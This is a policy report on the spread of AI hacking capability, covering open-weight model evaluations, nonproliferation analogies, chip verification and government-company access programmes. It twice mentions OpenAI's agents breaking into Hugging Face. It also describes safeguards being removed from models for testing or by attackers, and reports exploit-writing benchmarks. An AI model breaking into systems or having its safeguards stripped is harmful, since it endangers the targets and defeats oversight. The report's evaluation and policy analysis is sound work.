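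Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also describe only past models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but in April two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever observed. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

AISI calculated that a full attempt to attack a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although each attempt would be less likely to succeed.

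### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests.

In ExploitBench, a model receives one of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. The test also records partial progress, such as causing a crash. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

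In the second test, the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

These results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. In the network test, the evaluators gave each model initial access and deliberately left a route to the end. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The one success shows that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network if someone gives it initial access.

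The evaluators also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what a criminal could get from K3 and from an American model may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. That would make sense if the teacher model's safeguards blocked the relevant answers, but nobody has shown that they did.

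Within weeks, Z.ai had a stronger model for this purpose. On 14 August the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. In September an American developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding without naming the developer and concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind.

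### Restricting open release at home

The main argument for restricting open release is that a release cannot be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix safeguards that fail. AISI says that once a model's weights are open, anyone can remove its safeguards and run copies unmonitored. The House committee says removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. It also cites reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but not that this attacker would have failed without one.

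Defenders also use open-weight models. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used them to fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and no provider can withdraw it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to states without leading developers, in case they lose access to American models, as many users did in June. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

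Restricting American developers would delay attackers only if no foreign developer had published a comparable model. Blocking the release of an American model no better than GLM-5.3 would therefore not delay them. Blocking one as good as the best closed models might delay them by four to seven months, which is how long Chinese developers currently take to publish an equivalent. As long as that lag stays so short, the US government cannot impose the delay of a year or two that Toner thinks many people want.

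No American rule requires developers to get approval before publishing model weights, and export controls exempt published material. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of model development or distribution.

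### Restricting the use of foreign models

The House committee published its findings on 20 November 2026 in a joint report with the Select Committee on China. Airbnb told the investigators that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding software on a Moonshot model. The committees compare this use of Chinese models with that of Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

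They argue that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies will struggle to trace a model that others have adapted and renamed. They also expect licence terms to get worse, since some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Their Republican chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek's technology from their systems under a Department of Homeland Security order. As of late November, the wider proposals were only recommendations.

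Opponents point to the cost. According to Fedasiuk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. The committees accept that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a company can run downloaded weights on its own computers without sending data to the Chinese developer, though this does not rule out behaviour that someone trained into the model.

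A ban on Chinese models that covered only federal systems and power companies would affect few users, and they could switch to more expensive models. A general ban would cost far more and be much harder to enforce. Neither ban would stop attackers, who can download the weights regardless of what American companies are allowed to use. These proposals are best judged as protection against dependence on China.

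### Which tools reach these routes

Chip controls affect both routes indirectly, by making it more expensive for a Chinese developer to train a student model or an open-weight one, which delays its release. Once the weights are public, the controls can still limit how many copies someone runs, but an extortion gang may need only one copy.

Customer checks and information-sharing reduce how much a copier can collect. They work only if every developer with a strong enough model applies them, since keeping one model private achieves little if a comparable one is on sale. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reportedly matched Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits within about five months. According to the security agencies, Z.ai had by then collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, one of the two models in which AISI saw a jump in cyber ability in April.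 Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 learned to write exploits from those tokens.

Supply partnerships have little effect on open release, because anyone can download a published model without an agreement with Washington. A government can prevent an open release only before publication, and only if it can regulate or persuade the developer. For the leading open-weight models of 2026, the Chinese government is the one in that position. The House committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so, or agreed with Washington to hold back models above a certain level of ability, others would have to wait until they could train such models themselves, which becomes cheaper every year.

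## Nonproliferation and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Washington cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model's weights, or a Dutch company from selling a chipmaking machine, unless another government cooperates. A nonproliferation regime makes such cooperation lasting. It supplements one state's export controls with shared rules, verification that members follow them, a bargain with states that forgo the dangerous capability, and penalties for cheating. A buyer refused by one supplier can go to another if suppliers don't share rules, and states that lack the capability have little reason to join without a bargain.

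### How the nuclear regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to make or acquire them. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

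The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. Between visits, the agency monitors the material with seals and cameras. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and tries to detect a loss of that size in time for governments to act. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions, although any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

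In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and sell some of them only to countries that accept IAEA inspections. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, so each member enforces them through its own export controls.

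In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partly responsible, since many states also had allies to protect them or found the weapons too expensive.

### A proposal aimed at rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for applying this model to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep AI that could help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

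Their plan has three parts. Compute security means knowing where the advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Governments would monitor shipments, track inventories, warn allies about suspicious orders and confirm that owners have scrapped obsolete chips. Information security protects model weights from theft, including by a developer's own staff. AI security consists of safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

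Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect the superpowers to restrain each other through deterrence, because each could sabotage the other's data centres if the other seemed close to dominance. China could therefore be a partner in nonproliferation as well as a competitor, which makes their plan more realistic than one that relies on Beijing to help keep itself behind.

The plan targets a fixed level of capability, so Toner's argument about falling training costs applies to it. All three of its parts do little to limit open-weight models once they are public. For the plan to work, the countries that host leading developers would also have to agree on which models nobody may publish.

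### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, the physical input that let governments control the spread of nuclear weapons. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply that AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the best models within months.

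Hendrycks and colleagues have the stronger argument when it comes to frontier training, because advanced chips are a bottleneck there, as Huawei's dependence on stockpiled foreign memory shows. But every bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a developer can copy a finished model without making another chip. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains new models, but they do much less to stop existing models from spreading.

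Data centres for frontier training are at least as easy to find as nuclear plants. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a small city, needs a large grid connection and gives off heat that satellites can detect. By contrast, the public learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz only in 2002, when an opposition group exposed it. Finding out what happens inside a data centre is harder. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and find particles that show how far someone enriched uranium there years earlier, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of the models it helped to train.

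The cost of a nuclear weapon has also fallen, but slowly enough that the IAEA had time to adapt. Gas centrifuges replaced far larger enrichment plants over several decades, and a Pakistani network sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. They warn that with AI, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could break a regime that relied on a single chokepoint.

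Civilian and military uses are also easier to tell apart for nuclear technology than for AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. This distinction is imperfect because enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level. No measurement of an H100 chip can show whether its owner will use it to design medicines or nerve agents.

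Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, base their objection to the nuclear model on this difference. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and favour rules for particular uses. A supporter of nonproliferation can answer that the regime could cover only very large training runs, or models that tests show can write working exploits. That would leave most of the economy unaffected, but the tests come after training, and the skills that make a model good at hacking also make it good at ordinary programming.

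The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and submitted identical drafts of it in 1967, because each preferred a world with few nuclear states. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens from terrorists. But the controls that might help are the ones Washington already uses to hold China back, so Beijing has reason to distrust any agreement about chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China would lose some of that influence under an agreement to withhold the strongest open models, while American companies already keep their best models closed.

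### The case against extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan object more broadly that strict nonproliferation would require "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that are not causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 had all three features. They do not reject every such measure, but they think each feature requires stronger justification.

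Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to require more and more restrictions. Chip controls alone leave open-weight and hosted models available. To limit access to these, a government would need to license model releases and restrict who can use a capable model over the internet. It might then want to limit what researchers publish or where they work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop.

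Their alternative is to invest in resilience through defensive work much like the work Toner proposes. Some tools find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been freely available for years, and defenders made them part of normal security testing. Governments could pay experts to find flaws in the systems of hospitals and schools as well as those of technology companies.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. The lack of these defences weakens their case in practice. They also accept modest restrictions, including government testing before release, which could give defenders extra time, and chip controls, which they consider a normal way to protect a country's lead.

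Much of their argument depends on nonproliferation causing only a short delay. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most, slightly less than most of the measured lags for open-weight models. But those lags were measured with no agreement in place. If the American and Chinese governments both held back their countries' strongest models, an attacker would have to wait for a developer in a third country to build comparable ones. By Epoch AI's count, the two countries have over 80% of the computing power delivered since 2022, so the wait could be considerably longer.

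The two governments would have to enforce the agreement against their own companies, and a single leak of a model's weights could undo it for that model. The current lag is good evidence against one country trying this alone, but much weaker evidence about what the two could achieve together.

### What inspectors would have to check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions Haydn Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Another proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", would cap the number of operations a chip can perform. Both proposals assume that inspectors can learn how governments and companies use their chips.

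Suppose two governments agreed to tell each other about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would first need a count of existing chips and of new ones as they left the factories. They would then have to look for undeclared data centres and check that the declared ones were not secretly running a larger job, all without learning companies' trade secrets or governments' military secrets.

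Small errors in counting AI chips would matter. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, they would be missing the equivalent of 230,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error could conceal the loss of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore relies on cameras, seals and frequent inspections as well as on records of the material.

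Ansari identifies 20 hardware-level mechanisms that could help and rates how close each is to use. He based the ratings on published research, not on his own tests of the devices. The table gives his ratings for the five monitoring mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now | Miss privately owned clusters |
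| Automatic classification of workloads | Whether chips are training an AI model | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Little evidence on deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is behind an account | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Large clusters, including undeclared ones | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing |
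| Metering on the chip | How much computation each chip has done | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Current methods are best at finding large clusters and checking operators who cooperate. One classifier used signs such as power and network use to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work, as a government breaking a treaty would. Power monitoring also misses small projects. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes use.

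Metering would give inspectors the figure they most need, which is how much computing a chip has done. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and the chip stops unless the allowance is renewed. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the main chip. This is easier to protect, but a cheat has to defeat only one device. The cheapest option would use counters already in Nvidia's chips, but these were designed for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can tamper with them.

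Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread enough for inspectors to rely on. If development began at the end of 2026, inspectors could start relying on it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Methods for proving what a training run did, and for enforcing limits inside the chip, are also immature. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. Meanwhile, the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips may be ending. If China builds a large chip industry of its own, it will have to agree to put the same devices in its chips.

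Ansari argues that hardware for verifying a treaty should reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, so that inspectors know when to ask questions. It does not have to be impossible to break into. The two governments could start with what already works, by counting new chips, declaring the largest data centres and allowing visits to them. This would make a huge cluster hard to hide, though it would not show what every declared chip was doing. The location checks that Congress has considered for exported chips would help with the count.

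### Agreements among suppliers

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, is the main international group for controls on dual-use goods. Its 42 members agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive technologies, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Wassenaar is a poor basis for an AI regime. It has no inspectors, and China and Taiwan are not members. Russia is a member and can block updates to the lists, because changes require consensus. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have agreed many new controls outside the group. In 2024, for example, BIS began to exempt some exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on chipmaking equipment and other new technologies.

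In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the AI supply chain. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) lists the partners as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, India, Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories aim to protect items that would give a hostile party a substantial military or intelligence advantage if it stole or diverted them. They also plan joint working groups on subjects including supply chains and AI security.

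This could be the start of a suppliers' group. But the Netherlands, home to the most important toolmaker, and Taiwan, home to the most important chipmaker, are not on the list. China is not on it either, and its foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments had one narrow understanding on AI before 2026. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of formal AI talks in the United States in September 2026.

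Both governments then announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

A US-China incident channel could matter if AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate American attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies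 to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

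At the summit Trump also opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". The two positions are compatible if he wants an agreement with China alone, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Trump and Xi are also due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

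None of the announced understandings specifies a model, chip or capability that the two countries will keep from anyone else. They include no inspections or penalties, and no incentives for states that forgo the technology. The promise about military decisions concerns how the two armed forces use AI, which is at most arms control rather than nonproliferation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought talks could still build some confidence.

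The closest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit any country's weapons. The two governments opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature five years later, after agreeing that they did not want other countries to have nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have not yet said which AI capabilities they would both want to keep from other countries.

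## Partnerships between governments and AI companies

The US government can make agreements with American AI developers without waiting for the Chinese government. These partnerships take four forms, which people often fail to distinguish.

A developer may let government experts test a model before release. It may give a new model to selected users first, or only to them. It may also work with security agencies to protect its models' weights from theft, and exchange information with agencies and other companies about attacks, misuse and software flaws.

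| Kind of partnership | What the company gives | What the government gives | Route it narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early access to the model, often with weaker safeguards | Expert testers and secret knowledge of threats | Use over the internet and open release, if the developer acts on the results |
| Restricted access | Delayed sales and checks on customers | Advice on whom to admit | Use over the internet, and some distillation |
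| Protection of weights | Money, and slower work for its own staff | Intelligence on attackers and security expertise | Theft |
| Sharing of threat information | Records of attacks, banned accounts and flaws | Warnings, links between cases and prosecutions | Misuse of hosted models, and distillation |

Restricted access and better security directly limit who can obtain a model. Testing and information-sharing help only if someone acts on the results, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google try to do when they compare records of suspected distillation.

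### Testing by the American and British institutes

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute, the US testing body, in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

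Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Testers can then see what a thief, or a customer who got around the safeguards, could do with the model. National security experts from other agencies can join the tests through a task force called TRAINS.

AISI, its British counterpart, does similar work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company gave both institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Such access also gives the institutes a standard for judging foreign models such as Kimi K3.

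CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a bad result does not by itself delay a release. Tom's Hardware adds that the center has no permanent legal standing, because Congress has not passed a law to establish it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the most complete example of restricted access. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos Preview, a model it thought could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It decided not to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

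Partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws, and agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The US government's role was small at first. Anthropic chose the partners and described only "ongoing discussions" with American officials. The government soon became more involved. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) mentions reports that the White House held up a wider rollout, partly because it feared a shortage of computing power.

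According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, on 2 June, and each had to meet its security requirements. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

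Anthropic then loosened the restriction in stages. Nine weeks after the launch, it put Fable 5 on general release but blocked security work useful to attackers as well as defenders. In August it let business customers scan their own code with the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot question the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an attack. Some risk remains, because an attacker can learn where to look from a report of an unpatched flaw in widely used code.

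On 6 October Anthropic announced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for, and said that Glasswing's members would move into one of them. For the previous six months, only approved users had been able to use the least restricted models directly, and this limit had no end date.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

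Fixing open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%.

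The figures were little better when Glasswing was almost five months old. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic listed 26,153 findings but had reported only about a tenth of them to maintainers. Its public ledger showed 202 fixes, while its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and a maintainer had rated, the model rated 92% as serious and the maintainers 51%.

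Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of checked findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But the withdrawn and duplicate entries make up only 9% of the ledger, which would fit Anthropic's claim if the rest proved valid. Maintainers have not yet judged most of the others.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. Mozilla's results are some evidence against his first claim, though its staff may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this does not explain why its ledger and dashboard don't match.

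Defenders had less time than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. About three months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which reportedly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. This was less than five months after Glasswing began. Companies with their own code and security staff could do a lot in that time, but volunteer maintainers could not. A longer restriction would have helped the volunteers only if someone had also supplied people to check reports and write patches. In August Anthropic announced another $35 million for open-source security, but in the form of credits for using its models.

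### OpenAI's access programmes

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added higher access levels for people who could show that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI was opening the programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, while reserving GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest levels. Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare and Nvidia were among the companies that joined.

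In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which works in a similar way. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* explains that OpenAI's general models have filters that block most security requests, and that Daybreak removes many of these filters for approved users. Daybreak restricts a kind of use, whereas Glasswing in its first weeks restricted a whole model. Everyone else can still buy OpenAI's model for other work, and can try to get around the filters or distil its other skills.

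OpenAI later added a basic level called Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, and another called Daybreak Red. In August it expanded a programme for security companies that build its models into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Companies apply to join, and OpenAI's engineers help those it accepts test their products and add safeguards before launch.

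Admitting thousands of individuals gets the tools to small teams that Glasswing left out, but it also gives impostors more chances to gain access. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 had presented their attack as defensive testing. An identity check makes such deception harder, though a criminal may still steal an approved user's account.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. OpenAI has since made a global commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026), but a small hospital will still need someone who can install the fixes.

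### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the government a formal role in testing AI models and restricting access to them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

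The 30 days come before trusted partners get access, not before general release. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 March could release it to them by 31 March and sell it to the public some weeks later. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days for the review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

Trump also told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a clearinghouse with companies that join voluntarily. Its staff are to coordinate searches for software flaws, check the findings and decide which patches are most urgent. This threat-sharing is aimed at the bottleneck that slowed Glasswing. The order also prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

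Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished it in August, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy is easy to justify for the tests, since publishing them would show attackers which skills worry the government, but harder to justify for the rules on how a developer enters the process and how officials choose partners.

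### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government used this kind of arrangement before the review existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) adds that officials decided case by case, that their criteria remained unclear, and that they wanted to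 give intelligence agencies time to spot threats.

OpenAI said the model could find flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company called the limit on access a short-term step and objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners as well as attackers.

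Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the restriction at the end of June, which would mean it lasted only days. In that time, testers can find an obvious weakness in a model's safeguards, but defenders can do little, since serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will then assess it, and a board committee will oversee the process.

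Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's. They did promise to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

The accord does little to limit diffusion. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concerns whether models behave as their makers intend. None of the four commitments covers who may use a model, when a company may publish its weights or how it must protect them from theft.

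### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection against theft, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Assumed effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
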